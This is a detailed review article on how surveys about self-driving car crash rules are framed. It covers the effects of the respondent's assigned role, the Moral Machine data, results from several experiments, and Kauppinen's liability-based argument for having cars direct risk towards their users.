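# Asking the public about self-driving car crash rules: pedestrian-protective, passenger-protective or neutral framing, and what follows for implementation

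## The question, and what surveys about crash rules ask

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a car that steers and brakes without relying on a person. It will sometimes be unable to avoid a collision, and its movements just before impact can shift danger between the people inside it and the people outside. Since the mid-2010s, psychologists have been asking the public how an AV should distribute that danger.

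In the simplest version of the problem, an AV carrying one passenger approaches a crossing where one pedestrian is walking, and it cannot stop. If it stays on course, the pedestrian dies. If it swerves into a barrier, the passenger dies. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, presented this case to American adults after telling each of them to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an onlooker, and the answers shifted with the role. A designer who wants to follow public opinion must therefore decide which role's answers to use.

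### Why there has to be a rule at all

A crash rule is any instruction, weighting or legal requirement that affects who bears the danger when an AV cannot avoid a collision. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include rules that don't mention passengers or pedestrians. "Brake hard and never leave the lane" is a crash rule because anyone standing in the lane bears the danger. A penalty in the planning software that is higher for hitting a person than for hitting a wall is also a crash rule.

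Human drivers seldom follow such rules. They have a split second to react, and Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) note in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* that people generally do not expect them to respond optimally, and so may excuse a wrong decision. A control system can estimate the outcomes of several manoeuvres within milliseconds, using criteria its makers set long before the car reached the road. According to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, the new element is that people can decide the consequences of an unavoidable accident in advance. The same code also runs in many cars, so a bias in it, intended or not, repeats across a fleet. A manufacturer cannot avoid the choice by ignoring it, because the car's default behaviour will still affect who is at risk.

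Situations in which a car must choose between one certain death and another may be very rare, and nobody has a good estimate of how often they occur. The better reason to care about them is that they can represent a pattern across many journeys. Following an argument by the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and others, Kallioinen and colleagues treat the dilemma as a question about whether it would be acceptable for AVs to harm fewer people overall if a larger share of those harmed were pedestrians. Small differences in how much room a car leaves a cyclist, or how readily it brakes, could produce such a pattern even if no car ever faced a trolley-like emergency.

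### How a question can lean

Framing is how a researcher presents a question (role, wording, picture, time allowed) while the situation described stays the same. Research on framing effects predates AVs. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people dilemmas in which one group or another had to die. They described the choice as killing to half the participants and as saving to the other half. The wording strongly influenced the answers, even though the outcomes were identical.

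In a pedestrian-protective framing, the researcher puts the respondent in the pedestrian's place or presents protecting pedestrians as the aim. A passenger-protective framing does the same for the passenger. In an observer framing, the respondent judges as an onlooker or as a voter on a general rule.

These names describe the question, not the rule that comes out of it. People asked from the pedestrian's side do not necessarily want cars that protect pedestrians. In the one-against-one case, about 23% of the people whom Frank and colleagues told to imagine being the pedestrian still chose to save the passenger. Similarly, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, found that most people in the passenger's role would give up their own life to save several pedestrians. A legislature could also adopt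 a strongly pedestrian-protective rule without surveying the public.

A question about crash rules can lean in at least six ways:

- The assigned role: "you are the passenger" in one version, "you are the pedestrian" in another.
- The stated aim: *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reproduces a survey scale that runs from "Protect the passenger at all costs" to "Maximize the number of lives saved", with pedestrians named at neither end.
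- The picture: Frank and colleagues showed an image of the person concerned to respondents in the passenger's or pedestrian's role, and no such image to the onlookers.
- The default path of the car: in one version the car is heading for the pedestrian and must swerve to save them, in another it is heading for the barrier and must swerve to save its passenger.
- The order of the options: a survey might always show the pedestrian's death first.
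- The time allowed: Frank and colleagues gave some people five seconds to answer and others thirty.

Not all of these matter equally. When Frank and colleagues reversed the default path, they found no clear change in the answers. The evidence on the medium is mixed. Pucci and Gagliardi's (2025) review of 29 works, *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, includes one small experiment, with 40 people, in which 95% chose to sacrifice one person for five in virtual reality, compared with 76% when reading a text. In two other experiments, on driving dilemmas, using a headset rather than a flat screen made little difference. Researchers can easily balance some of the six, for instance by shuffling the order of the options. Role is harder to balance because every respondent has to be given one, and making them an onlooker is also a choice.

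### The trolley problem and its two labels

The format comes from a 1967 thought experiment by the British philosopher Philippa Foot, in which the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. Judith Jarvis Thomson later named this the "trolley problem" and built variants of it. In the best known, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley and most would not push the man, although each act sacrifices one person to save five.

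Researchers on AVs kept the two forced outcomes but changed who is at risk. The driver in Foot's case is in no danger, whereas in the AV version one of the possible victims is sitting in the vehicle and may have bought it. Respondents who imagine themselves in the vehicle therefore have their own lives at stake in the answer, which makes the respondent's role worth measuring.

Surveys about crash rules take their format from the trolley problem, along with the labels "utilitarian" and "deontological". On the utilitarian view, the right act is the one with the best overall outcome, which in these dilemmas usually means saving the most lives. A utilitarian would divert the trolley and, on a simple count of lives, would also push the man. On the deontological view, morality consists of duties and prohibitions, and some acts are wrong however many lives they save. A deontologist may refuse to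 push the man because of the prohibition on killing an innocent person.

Survey researchers use "utilitarian" and "deontological" as shorthand for answers, and the labels are weak evidence of a respondent's reasons. Someone can choose to save five people over one without holding any moral theory. The shorthand fails when the choice is between one life and another, because one person dies either way. It can also mislead. Frank and colleagues use "deontological" in their introduction for refusing to sacrifice the passengers of one's own car, but in their abstract for the opposite choice, the hurried decision to sacrifice the passenger and spare the pedestrian. Readers will learn more from who lives and who dies in each answer than from its label.

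### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind was the Moral Machine, an online game that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions that some 2.3 million people had made by December 2017. The answers came from 233 countries and territories, in ten languages.

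A visitor saw two drawings side by side of an AV whose brakes had suddenly failed. In one it stayed on course and in the other it swerved, and each outcome killed a different group of one to five characters. The visitor clicked on an answer to the question "What should the self-driving car do?" for each of thirteen dilemmas a session. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human answers, reproduces the written description of one dilemma, in which the car either stays on course and kills a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing, or swerves into a concrete barrier and kills its passengers (a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman).

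The characters came from a set of twenty that included doctors, athletes, a homeless person, a dog and a cat. Software drew each dilemma from about 26 million possibilities. It also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing and which outcome appeared on the left, so the design itself controlled for two of the six leanings.

For each attribute, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more likely people were to spare characters with it than characters with its opposite. The three largest gaps in probability were for humans over pets (0.58), more lives over fewer (0.51) and the young over the elderly (0.49). The gap for pedestrians over passengers was 0.1, the second smallest of nine. They computed it using only dilemmas that set passengers against pedestrians at a crossing without signals, so that jaywalking could not distort the comparison. In every such dilemma one group lives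 and the other dies, so the two probabilities add up to one and a gap of 0.1 is a split of roughly 55 to 45. The split for humans over pets is about 79 to 21.

Even the 55 to 45 split is less reliable than the number of clicks suggests, because the players chose to take part. About 70% of those who gave their details were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census figures for age, sex, income and education, the preference between pedestrians and passengers was the only one of the nine to change direction or rank. However, this weak preference was about equally strong in all three groups of countries they identified. The worldwide result can fairly be called a slight lean towards pedestrians, but it would be unwise to base a rule on it.

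Offering only two options also frames the question. Paulo and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, who first forced a choice and found that 96% of respondents wanted AVs to save children over the elderly. When respondents could also choose to treat both alike, the figure fell to 22%. The wording exaggerated this drop, because only the new option did not mention killing. After Bigman and Gray corrected this in a second study, 39% still favoured the young and 61% preferred equal treatment, while 82% still favoured saving more lives. The Moral Machine team replied that its players could adjust their results afterwards with sliders, and that the strong preferences remained. Paulo and colleagues doubt that this settles the matter, since people may not like to contradict what they have just chosen. It is also unclear whether respondents took "equal"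 to mean that a car should ignore personal features or that it should in effect toss a coin, which would often kill the larger group.

The viewpoint respondents are asked to take matters most for this question. MIT Media Lab's page on the *Moral Machine* describes people judging "as an outside observer". The game did not tell players to imagine riding in the car or standing on the crossing. Its 39.6 million decisions were therefore made under an observer framing, though players could picture themselves in any role or none.

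Awad and colleagues wrote that they wanted the Moral Machine experiment to start a global conversation, in which people would express their preferences to the companies that design the algorithms and the officials who regulate them. They warned policymakers not to treat the data as the "final word on societal preferences", and stated in their supplementary material that they did not endorse valuing some humans above others. They also conceded that the game assumed perfect knowledge of who was in the road and who would die, which no real car has. But they argued that ethicists' solutions would be useless if citizens rejected them and refused to adopt self-driving cars. Much of the later dispute comes from this argument, because it makes public opinion a constraint on crash rules without settling how to ask the public for it.

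There are five positions on how, or whether, to ask the public about crash rules. Some would ask from the pedestrian's side, arguing that people on foot face a danger they did not create and that research has given them too little attention. Others would ask from the passenger's side, because a rule that riders reject may keep AVs off the road. Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan raised this worry in 2016, when they found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a greater number but preferred to buy cars that would not. A third group wants a neutral question, such as the one in *Autonomous Vehicles*, by Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, which gives the respondent an even chance of being the passenger or the pedestrian. A fourth would replace the one-off survey with a varied group of citizens who receive balanced information and discuss it before judging. The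 fifth would leave the rule to experts and the law, arguing that a majority's preference, however carefully elicited, cannot settle whose life a machine may put at risk.

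## How much the respondent's assigned role changes the answer

All five positions are responses to the same experimental finding, that people tend to favour the rule that saves the person whose role the researcher has given them. Several teams have found this effect, which psychologists call self-protective bias, but they have had more trouble establishing how large it is and whether it fades when people have longer to think.

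### One life against one

Frank and colleagues ran seven studies. For the first, they recruited 807 American adults online and analyzed the responses of 609. Each person saw drawings of the two outcomes of the one-against-one case and clicked on the one they thought right for an AV. Everyone made one decision in one role and had either five or thirty seconds to make it.

Most people in every role spared the pedestrian. The share who chose the pedestrian's death was 22.8% in the pedestrian's role, 32.4% in the passenger's role and 30.7% among onlookers, a difference of at most about ten percentage points. Time to decide had a larger effect. In the hurried group, 21.5% chose the pedestrian's death, compared with 36.5% of those who had longer.

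Researchers usually express such differences as odds ratios, where the odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't. In the pedestrian's role, 22.8% of respondents chose the pedestrian's death and 77.2% didn't, so the odds were about 0.30. In the passenger's role, the shares were 32.4% and 67.6%, so the odds were about 0.48. The ratio of the second odds to the first is 1.62, where 1 would mean that role made no difference. After adjusting for sex, age and driving habits, Frank and colleagues put the ratio at 1.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 2.65, so on that evidence alone the true effect could be close to nothing or fairly large.

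The team found similar ratios repeatedly, which suggests the effect is real. When they reversed the car's default path in Study 2 and pooled the new answers with the old, the ratio was 1.81, with an interval from 1.27 to 2.57. Their other online estimates ranged from 1.55 to 1.86. Some of these estimates share participants because the team pooled neighbouring studies, and those from Studies 5 and 6 were too imprecise to exclude chance, but all were in the same direction.

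In Study 5, with 302 people, the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian were 2.23 times higher when the drawing showed the passenger in the back rather than in the front left seat, even though neither drawing had a steering wheel and the instructions stressed that the car drove itself. The share who sacrificed the pedestrian rose from 18.4% to 44.9% among people in the passenger's role and from 15.7% to 30.0% among those in the pedestrian's role. It hardly changed among onlookers.

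Frank and colleagues suggest that people hold whoever sits in the "driver's" seat partly responsible for what the car does. Each of the six groups had only about 50 people, so the percentages are rough, but the seat had a larger estimated effect than the assigned role in the same study. The team's earlier drawings had all shown a passenger in that seat, which may have somewhat reduced sympathy for passengers.

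In Study 6, the team expected people to be harsher on a pedestrian who crossed against a red light, but the 608 respondents were more lenient, with an odds ratio of 0.61 for sacrificing the pedestrian. The researchers then realised that people could have read the red light in the drawing as the car's. In Study 7 they drew separate lights for the car and the pedestrians, and the odds ratio rose to 3.63, so the ambiguous light had apparently reversed the earlier result.

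### How many lives a change of role is worth

An odds ratio is hard to judge on its own. The number of people in the car is a useful comparison, since almost everyone agrees that it should matter.

In Study 3, Frank and colleagues added a second passenger and kept the single pedestrian. When they pooled these answers with those from Study 2, the extra passenger multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian by 1.93. Asking people to imagine being the passenger rather than the pedestrian had about the same effect, multiplying the odds by 1.86. In Study 4, the team made the second passenger a child, which produced no clear further change (odds ratio 1.06), and parents of young children answered much like everyone else.

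Study 7 compares the roles more fully. The team brought 128 people, with an average age of 25, into a laboratory in Denmark and showed them 28 dilemmas. These varied the number of passengers and pedestrians (one, two or four of each), the presence of children, the default path and whether the pedestrian was jaywalking. Every participant judged the full set three times, first as an onlooker and then in the other two roles in random order, making 84 decisions each. Some participants had five seconds per decision and the others sixty.

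| Role | Sacrificed the pedestrians, five seconds | Sacrificed the pedestrians, sixty seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32.1% | 43.1% |
| Onlooker | 38.8% | 49.6% |
| Passenger | 54.9% | 57.9% |

Respondents' odds of sacrificing the pedestrians were 2.87 times as high in the passenger's role as in the pedestrian's. They were 2.24 times as high with two passengers as with one, and 4.59 times as high with four. Suppose a quarter of a group in the pedestrian's role would sacrifice the pedestrian in a dilemma with one passenger, which is odds of one to three. Giving the same group the passenger's role would raise the share to about 49%. If the group kept the pedestrian's role, the share would be 43% with two passengers and about 60% with four. With both the passenger's role and a second passenger, it would be 68%.

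The assigned role changed nothing about the crash, but it affected respondents' answers more than one additional life did and less than three additional lives did. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive numerical weights from survey answers. A rule fitted to answers from the passenger role would give one passenger roughly the weight that a rule fitted to answers from the pedestrian role gives to between two and four. Jaywalking, like three additional passengers, affected the answers more than role did.

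The regression gives a ratio of 2.87, while the raw shares give a little over 2, because the regression holds the dilemma constant and the raw shares average over very different dilemmas. The laboratory design may also have enlarged the effect, since someone who judges the same 28 pictures as an onlooker, a passenger and a pedestrian can easily guess that the role is supposed to matter. The ratios were lower in the online studies, where each person had only one role. But the ratio for a second passenger was also lower online, so the effect of role relative to an extra passenger varied less than either ratio. Role mattered about as much as one extra passenger online, and somewhat more in the laboratory.

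Frank and colleagues' confidence interval for the estimate of 2.87, from 2.57 to 3.21, is probably too narrow. Their regression uses 10,752 observations from only 128 people, and they report no adjustment for repeated answers from the same person. This has a limited effect on the role estimate, because each participant answered in every role and can be compared with themselves. The problem is more serious for the effect of time pressure, which differed between people, so the effective sample size there is much closer to 128 than to 10,752.

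### Where majorities agree

If a respondent's assigned role biases their answer by the equivalent of one or two lives, it should change the answer when the number of lives at risk on each side is similar, but not when one side has many more. Mayer and colleagues tested this in four experiments in Germany and ran a fifth to check whether people were answering honestly.

In Experiments 1a and 1b, participants weighed one passenger's life against the lives of one, two, five or ten pedestrians. In 2a and 2b, the team reversed the numbers, with one pedestrian against one, two, five or ten passengers. Participants in 1a (325 people) and 2a (312) were mainly students, with average ages of 24 and 25. The team repeated the tasks in 1b (365 people) and 2b (388) with members of an online research panel, whose average age was in the late forties. Each participant kept one role throughout and judged 16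 scenarios, with up to 15 seconds for each and a reminder of the role under every picture.

People in the passenger's role were always the least willing to sacrifice the passengers, and people in the pedestrian's role the most. But majorities in both roles chose to save the larger group once the numbers were uneven enough. Most people in the passenger's role accepted their own death to save as few as two pedestrians, and most people in the pedestrian's role accepted theirs to save several passengers. The second result conflicts with the German ethics commission's rule that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't.

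The results were different when the choice was between one pedestrian and one passenger. In Experiment 2b, most people in the pedestrian's role and most onlookers wanted to save the pedestrian, but people in the passenger's role did not. Frank and colleagues had found a majority for the pedestrian in all three roles. The reminder under every picture of which life was the respondent's own may explain part of the difference from these American results. Mayer (2022), in *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas*, a doctoral dissertation that covers the same experiments, reports that most people spared the pedestrian across all roles together, but this pooled figure doesn't show the disagreement between roles.

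Putting more people at risk did not always bring the roles closer together. Mayer and colleagues measured the gap between roles with an effect size, w, for which 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. Among the students in Experiment 1a, the gap between the passenger's and pedestrian's roles fell from 0.19 at one against one to 0.08 at one against ten. Among the panel members in Experiment 1b, it barely changed, from 0.12 to 0.11. Experiments 2a and 2b showed the same contrast. The panel members were older and had more driving experience, but the groups also differed in other ways, so the reason is unclear. Still, the contrast suggests that student samples overstate how easily people in different roles can agree.

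These tests also treat repeated answers as if they came from different people. In Experiment 1a, for example, 325 participants gave nearly 4,900 answers. Even under a harsh correction that counts all of a person's answers as one, the overall difference between the passenger's and pedestrian's roles would remain statistically significant in all four experiments. Some of the smaller differences would not, including the one between onlookers and passengers in Experiment 2b.

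Much of the effect of the respondent's assigned role may depend on the scenario making death certain. Kallioinen and colleagues showed 184 people a virtual-reality scene in which a car with two occupants approached two pedestrians in the road. Participants watched from inside the car, from the road or from the side, and chose the more acceptable of two manoeuvres. When the car could avoid the pedestrians by steering at a parked van, nearly everyone in every role wanted it to do so, with a fitted probability of 99%.

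When the alternative was a cliff edge, the figure fell to 53% and answers differed by role. Compared with passengers, the odds of accepting the cliff were 5.3 times higher among onlookers and 3.6 times higher among people in the pedestrian's role. Participants were also less confident about the cliff, averaging about 44 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 67 for the van.

Frank's and Mayer's teams both told respondents that someone would certainly die. In a real crash the car protects its passengers, and Frank and colleagues concede that passengers are more likely than pedestrians to survive. If actual collisions are more like the van scenario than the cliff scenario, role may matter less on the road than in a survey. This inference is tentative because a role effect has little room to appear when 99% of people give the same answer, and Kallioinen and colleagues had only about 23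 people in each of their eight groups.

They found even less difference between roles in an online study of 368 people from 24 countries. An animated car could stay on course and endanger one to four pedestrians, or swerve into a freight train and endanger its occupant. When the car was self-driving, people in all roles gave similar answers and were more willing to swerve once there were two pedestrians. With one pedestrian and one occupant at risk, they generally preferred to protect the occupant, unlike Frank and colleagues' respondents. Roles differed clearly only when a human was driving.

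### Whether people mean it when they choose to die

Survey respondents can give a self-sacrificing answer without risking anything, and it makes them look good. Mayer and colleagues designed their fifth experiment to test whether people were giving it for that reason. They put 1,380 panel members in the pedestrian's role in a single case where the car could kill either them or its five passengers. One group of 459 marked as true or false the statement that the car should sacrifice the five passengers to save the pedestrian.

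The other 921 answered in a way that hid their individual opinions. They saw the same statement alongside a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December", and said only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, or with both or neither. The researchers knew from German birth records that about 15.8% of people are born in those months, so they could estimate what share of the group agreed with the statement about the car.

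If a fraction *x* of people hold the selfish view, the share who tick "both or neither" should be 0.158*x* + 0.842(1 − *x*). The team could observe that share and solve for *x*. Some participants saw the opposite birthday statement, "between January and October", which gave a second estimate of *x*. The two estimates were statistically compatible, which suggests that people had understood the instructions.

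When asked directly, 41.0% of people said that five others should die in their place, compared with 40.1% under the anonymous method. With samples of this size, the direct question is unlikely to have missed more than about six percentage points of selfish answers. However, Mayer and colleagues tested only the pedestrian's role and only a choice between one life and five. Anonymity also removes the wish to impress a researcher, but not the wish to think well of oneself.

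People may flatter themselves less in a simulator because they have to act. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put people at the wheel of a virtual car and gave them four seconds to pick a lane. When the choice was between hitting one stranger and hitting two, only 7 of the 189 drivers whose data they analysed hit the two.

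In another set of trials, the empty lane ended in a chasm, so drivers could spare the people in the other lane only by driving to their own deaths. About half were willing to do this for the smallest group, which was two people, whereas nearly all would sacrifice one stranger to save two. Willingness rose with the size of the group, and in the best-fitting model, the turning point was between four and five people.

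Some participants said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone, so a few of those who drove into the group may have been choosing to injure others rather than die themselves. The participants were also driving the car, and passengers in an AV may feel differently.

*Framing self-sacrifice in the investigation of moral judgment* (Bruno et al., 2023) directly compared the roles of driver and AV passenger. In the study, 183 people, mostly students, read twelve dilemmas in Italian. The respondent was always inside the vehicle with one other person, driving in half the dilemmas and riding in an AV in the rest. Swerving always saved more people, but it killed the respondent in some dilemmas and saved them in the others.

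This design separates the respondent's survival from their role, since the respondent is always inside the car. In the AV dilemmas, most people chose to save the larger number either way, but the share fell from 84.15% when that also saved themselves to 64.95% when it meant their own death. The true gap may be wider, because in the self-saving cases the car had to swerve into pedestrians on a pavement, and some people may have refused for that reason alone.

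Respondents who were driving accepted their own death somewhat more often than AV passengers did, in 72.34% of decisions. The difference between drivers and AV passengers was not reliably larger in the self-sacrifice cases than in the others, but it is a reason not to assume that the drivers in Faulhaber and colleagues' study answered as passengers would have.

Bruno and colleagues also asked how acceptable each manoeuvre was, on a scale from 0 to 7. Saving more people scored 2.74 when it killed the respondent and 1.96 when it saved the respondent. The paper's abstract reports the reverse, but the results section and tables agree on these figures. People reported more shame and guilt after protecting themselves, and more anger after sacrificing themselves. They seem to have wanted to protect themselves while disapproving of doing so, which fits the finding that anonymity made no difference.

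People can approve of a crash rule and still not let the car apply it to them. *Willingness to take responsibility* (2024) reports video and text surveys about cars that drive themselves but let a human take over. When participants learned that the car would sacrifice its driver, 88.2% chose to take the wheel, including 77.4% of those who agreed that the driver should be the one to die. They may have wanted to escape or to make the final decision themselves. Someone in a fully autonomous vehicle could not take over.

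Respondents' answers also depend on who is in the car with them. According to *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* (2022), 78% of people who imagined riding alone would die to save ten pedestrians. The share fell when a relative or colleague rode with them and twenty pedestrians were in the road, although the ratio of lives was the same. A passenger-protective answer is therefore not always selfish, since it may reflect loyalty to a fellow passenger. Most private cars carry people who know each other, and a survey that puts the respondent alone in the car leaves that out.

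### What the onlooker's answer resembles

Frank and colleagues found that onlookers answered much like passengers, even though onlookers should have no self-protective bias, since neither outcome kills them. When the team combined its six online studies, onlookers were about as willing to sacrifice the pedestrian as people in the passenger's role, and clearly more willing than people in the pedestrian's role. The researchers concluded that the passenger's viewpoint comes to mind more easily, perhaps because most of their respondents used cars a lot. They warned that surveys of the American public would probably over-represent passengers as a result.

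This explanation would undermine the Moral Machine and every other survey that asks people to answer as observers if it were generally true, but it fits the data poorly. In the online studies, people who used cars more often were no more willing than others to sacrifice the pedestrian. In Study 7, frequent car users and car owners were slightly less willing. Almost everyone in the first study used cars frequently, which would make a link between car use and willingness to sacrifice the pedestrian hard to detect, but none of the results support one.

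Onlookers did not always side with passengers. In Study 7, the answers people gave as onlookers fell between those they gave in the other two roles, somewhat closer to the pedestrian's. But everyone played the onlooker first, so the effect of the role can't be separated from that of inexperience with the task. In Kallioinen and colleagues' cliff scene, onlookers sided with the pedestrians.

Mayer and colleagues' results suggest a simpler account, in which onlookers side with the larger group, whether it is pedestrians or passengers. When five or ten pedestrians faced one passenger, onlookers' answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of people in the pedestrian's role. When two or more passengers faced one pedestrian in Experiment 2b, onlookers' answers were indistinguishable from those of people in the passenger's role. With one life on each side, most onlookers saved the pedestrian.

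On this reading, an observer framing is reasonably safe for questions about the number of people at risk and least dependable in the one-against-one case, where observers have leaned different ways in different studies. Observers also have less conviction. In another of Kallioinen and colleagues' scenes, which set children against a larger group of adults, they were among the least confident in their answers whichever way they chose. Having nothing at stake may leave people with weaker opinions, and a survey that records only the choice counts a weak preference the same as a strong one.

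### Whether more time to think shrinks the gap

In Frank and colleagues' combined analysis of their online studies, the assigned role made a reliable difference among hurried respondents but not among those with more time. This suggests that role mainly affects first reactions, in which case a survey could correct for it simply by making people slow down.

The combined figure is misleading, though, because it averages opposite patterns. The table shows how many percentage points more often people sacrificed the pedestrians when assigned the passenger's role than when assigned the pedestrian's. A negative number means they did so more often in the pedestrian's role.

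| Study and dilemma | Gap when hurried | Gap with more time |
|---|---|---|
| 1: one passenger, one pedestrian | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| 2: the same, default path reversed | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| 3: two passengers, one pedestrian | 24.5 | −10.0 |
| 4: the same, one passenger a child | 22.9 | −6.6 |
| 7: mixed dilemmas, in the laboratory | 22.8 | 14.7 |

With one life on each side, extra time widened the gap between the roles. With two passengers against one pedestrian, it closed or even reversed the gap, because people in the pedestrian's role became more willing to accept their own death. In Study 3, only 4.3% of them accepted it when hurried, compared with 60.0% when they had longer. The reversals could easily be chance, since each group had only about 50 people. But the contrast between the two kinds of dilemma makes sense. Thinking helps people notice that two lives are more than one. When the numbers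 are equal, there is no such difference to notice, and extra time may just let people find reasons to save themselves.

The way the team separated hurried from unhurried respondents creates a further problem. The survey software could not enforce the time limits, so the researchers discarded anyone in the five-second group who took more than seven seconds and anyone in the thirty-second group who took less. This removed 198 people from Study 1, about a quarter of the sample, and between 27% and 29% from each of the next three studies. Because the exclusions removed slow responders from the hurried group and quick ones from the unhurried group, the groups differed in the sort of people they contained as well as in the time they had.

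This affects the comparison between roles less, because the same cutoffs applied in every role. In Studies 5 and 6, the team excluded nobody and found role effects of similar size. It affects the comparison between short and long thought a lot, so Study 7 is better evidence for that comparison. Its laboratory software enforced the time limits by repeating any dilemma that a participant failed to answer in time, and the team kept everyone in the analysis.

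In Study 7, the gap shrank by about a third, to nearly 15 points, when people had more time. It shrank mostly because people in the pedestrian's role became 11 points more willing to sacrifice the pedestrians, while people in the passenger's role moved by only 3. Slowing a survey down could therefore shift its results in the passengers' favour, as it did in this study.

Even sixty seconds is a short time, and participants spent it looking at a picture alone, without learning how crashes happen or hearing from anyone in the other role. The results show that a longer countdown can't be relied on to remove the bias, but they provide little evidence about what discussion might do.

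### Which answers hold in every role

Most of this evidence comes from Europe and the United States. Kallioinen and colleagues' online sample included many participants from Armenia and Russia, but they recruited through social media and university mailing lists. Researchers elsewhere have studied related questions. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022) covers public attitudes in Britain and Japan. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) ran two experiments at a Chinese university, with 254 and 269 people. Their respondents preferred to leave such decisions to human drivers rather than to AI, but all of them judged from a third-person view, so the experiments can't show whether role has the same influence in China.

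Within those limits, a designer could rely on some answers whichever role the survey assigned.

| Case | Same majority in every role? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more pedestrians against one passenger | Yes: save the pedestrians | Mayer and colleagues, Experiments 1a and 1b |
| Five passengers against one pedestrian | Yes: save the passengers | Mayer and colleagues, Experiments 2a and 2b; about 59% in the pedestrian's role in the fifth experiment |
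| Two pedestrians, or a parked van that the car could hit instead | Yes: hit the van | Kallioinen and colleagues, virtual reality |
| Two passengers against one pedestrian | No: the answer varies with role and time allowed | Frank and colleagues, Studies 3 and 4 |
| Two pedestrians, or a cliff that would endanger two occupants | No: passengers disagree with the other two roles | Kallioinen and colleagues, virtual reality |
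| One passenger against one pedestrian | Not reliably: most save the pedestrian, but the passenger's role broke ranks in one experiment | Frank and colleagues, Studies 1 and 2; Mayer and colleagues, Experiment 2b |

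## The case for asking from the pedestrian's side

When a self-driving car must endanger either one passenger or one pedestrian, survey results can depend on which role respondents are asked to imagine. One response is to deliberately give them the pedestrian's role. Four considerations favour this: passengers create the danger and benefit from the trip, they accept the car's rule by getting in, the car's steel shell protects them, and researchers have heard more from them than from pedestrians. But most of these are reasons for a car to protect pedestrians, and using them to justify the wording of a survey question requires a further argument.

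### Who creates the danger

The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020), argues that an AV should by default direct the larger share of an unavoidable risk towards its own user. His argument rests on liability. A person is liable to a harm if they have lost their right against it through something they did, so that imposing the harm would not wrong them. A careful driver whose brakes fail can be liable without having done anything wrong.

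Kauppinen argues that people become liable to accidental harm if they voluntarily did something that they could have known might force a danger on someone, and could have avoided it without unreasonable burden. In one of his cases, three students racing home from a party leap over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can spare them only by steering onto a footpath where a man is walking. Kauppinen holds that she must not, even though three lives are at stake rather than one. In another case, misleading signs send three marathon runners off their closed course and in front of a car. He holds that the runners keep their rights because they could not have known about the danger, so the driver should steer towards a single pedestrian to save them.

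Kauppinen then imagines a man whose well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control and heads for a woman sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or drive into a ravine with its user. The argument for the ravine has five main premises:

1. Even a careful user chooses to do something that may foreseeably put someone else in serious danger, and has reasonable alternatives.
2. Anyone who makes such a choice is liable, to some degree, if the danger arises.
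3. A person sunbathing in a park is not liable to harm from traffic.
4. A third party who can direct an unavoidable risk must direct it towards the liable person, unless something weightier intervenes, such as a catastrophe or a special obligation.
5. The car's programmer is a third party.

The fifth premise matters because a human driver in the same position might be entitled to save herself. A programmer's own life is not at stake, and he is asking the user, long before any crash, to accept only a minute chance of dying. Kauppinen concedes that a careful user's liability is low. Since two people cannot share one death, he suggests that the car could choose at random, perhaps with a four-fifths chance of risking the user's life and a one-fifth chance of risking the sunbather's.

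The first premise is the most disputed. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that a user whose car crashes did nothing different from any other user and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may remove blame but not liability. Public opinion seems closer to his view. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) note in *Not in Control, but Liable?* that ethical and legal analyses often excuse people from responsibility for harm beyond their control. But their Chinese and South Korean participants held the occupants of driverless cars, including robotaxis, more responsible for a pedestrian's injury than passengers in ordinary taxis. The participants expected the occupants to foresee what might happen, even though they didn't think the occupants had more control.

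The premise is weakest for some of the people AVs could help most. A child whose parents put them in the car didn't choose the trip. A disabled person with no other way to get to work could avoid the trip only by making an unreasonable sacrifice. Neither is liable under Kauppinen's own conditions, just as he fully excuses a driver who is the only person able to get a heart attack victim to hospital.

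Robotaxi customers are a harder case. Burri (2020) proposes in *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm* that an activity counts as foreseeably risk-imposing if a person may do it only while observing certain duties of care. An AV owner has duties of this kind, such as maintaining and updating the car. A robotaxi customer has hardly any, so by this test the customer looks more like a bus passenger than a driver, even if Zhai's participants thought otherwise.

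Riders could also argue that if AVs are safer than human drivers, choosing one reduces the danger to pedestrians. Philosophers tend to treat ordinary driving as a clear case of permissibly imposing risk, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016). Riding in a safer car should be easier to justify. This is a good reply to anyone who says that riders do wrong, but a weaker one to Kauppinen, who thinks that permissible acts can create liability. Kauppinen could also point out that the sunbather would have been safer still if the user had stayed at home.

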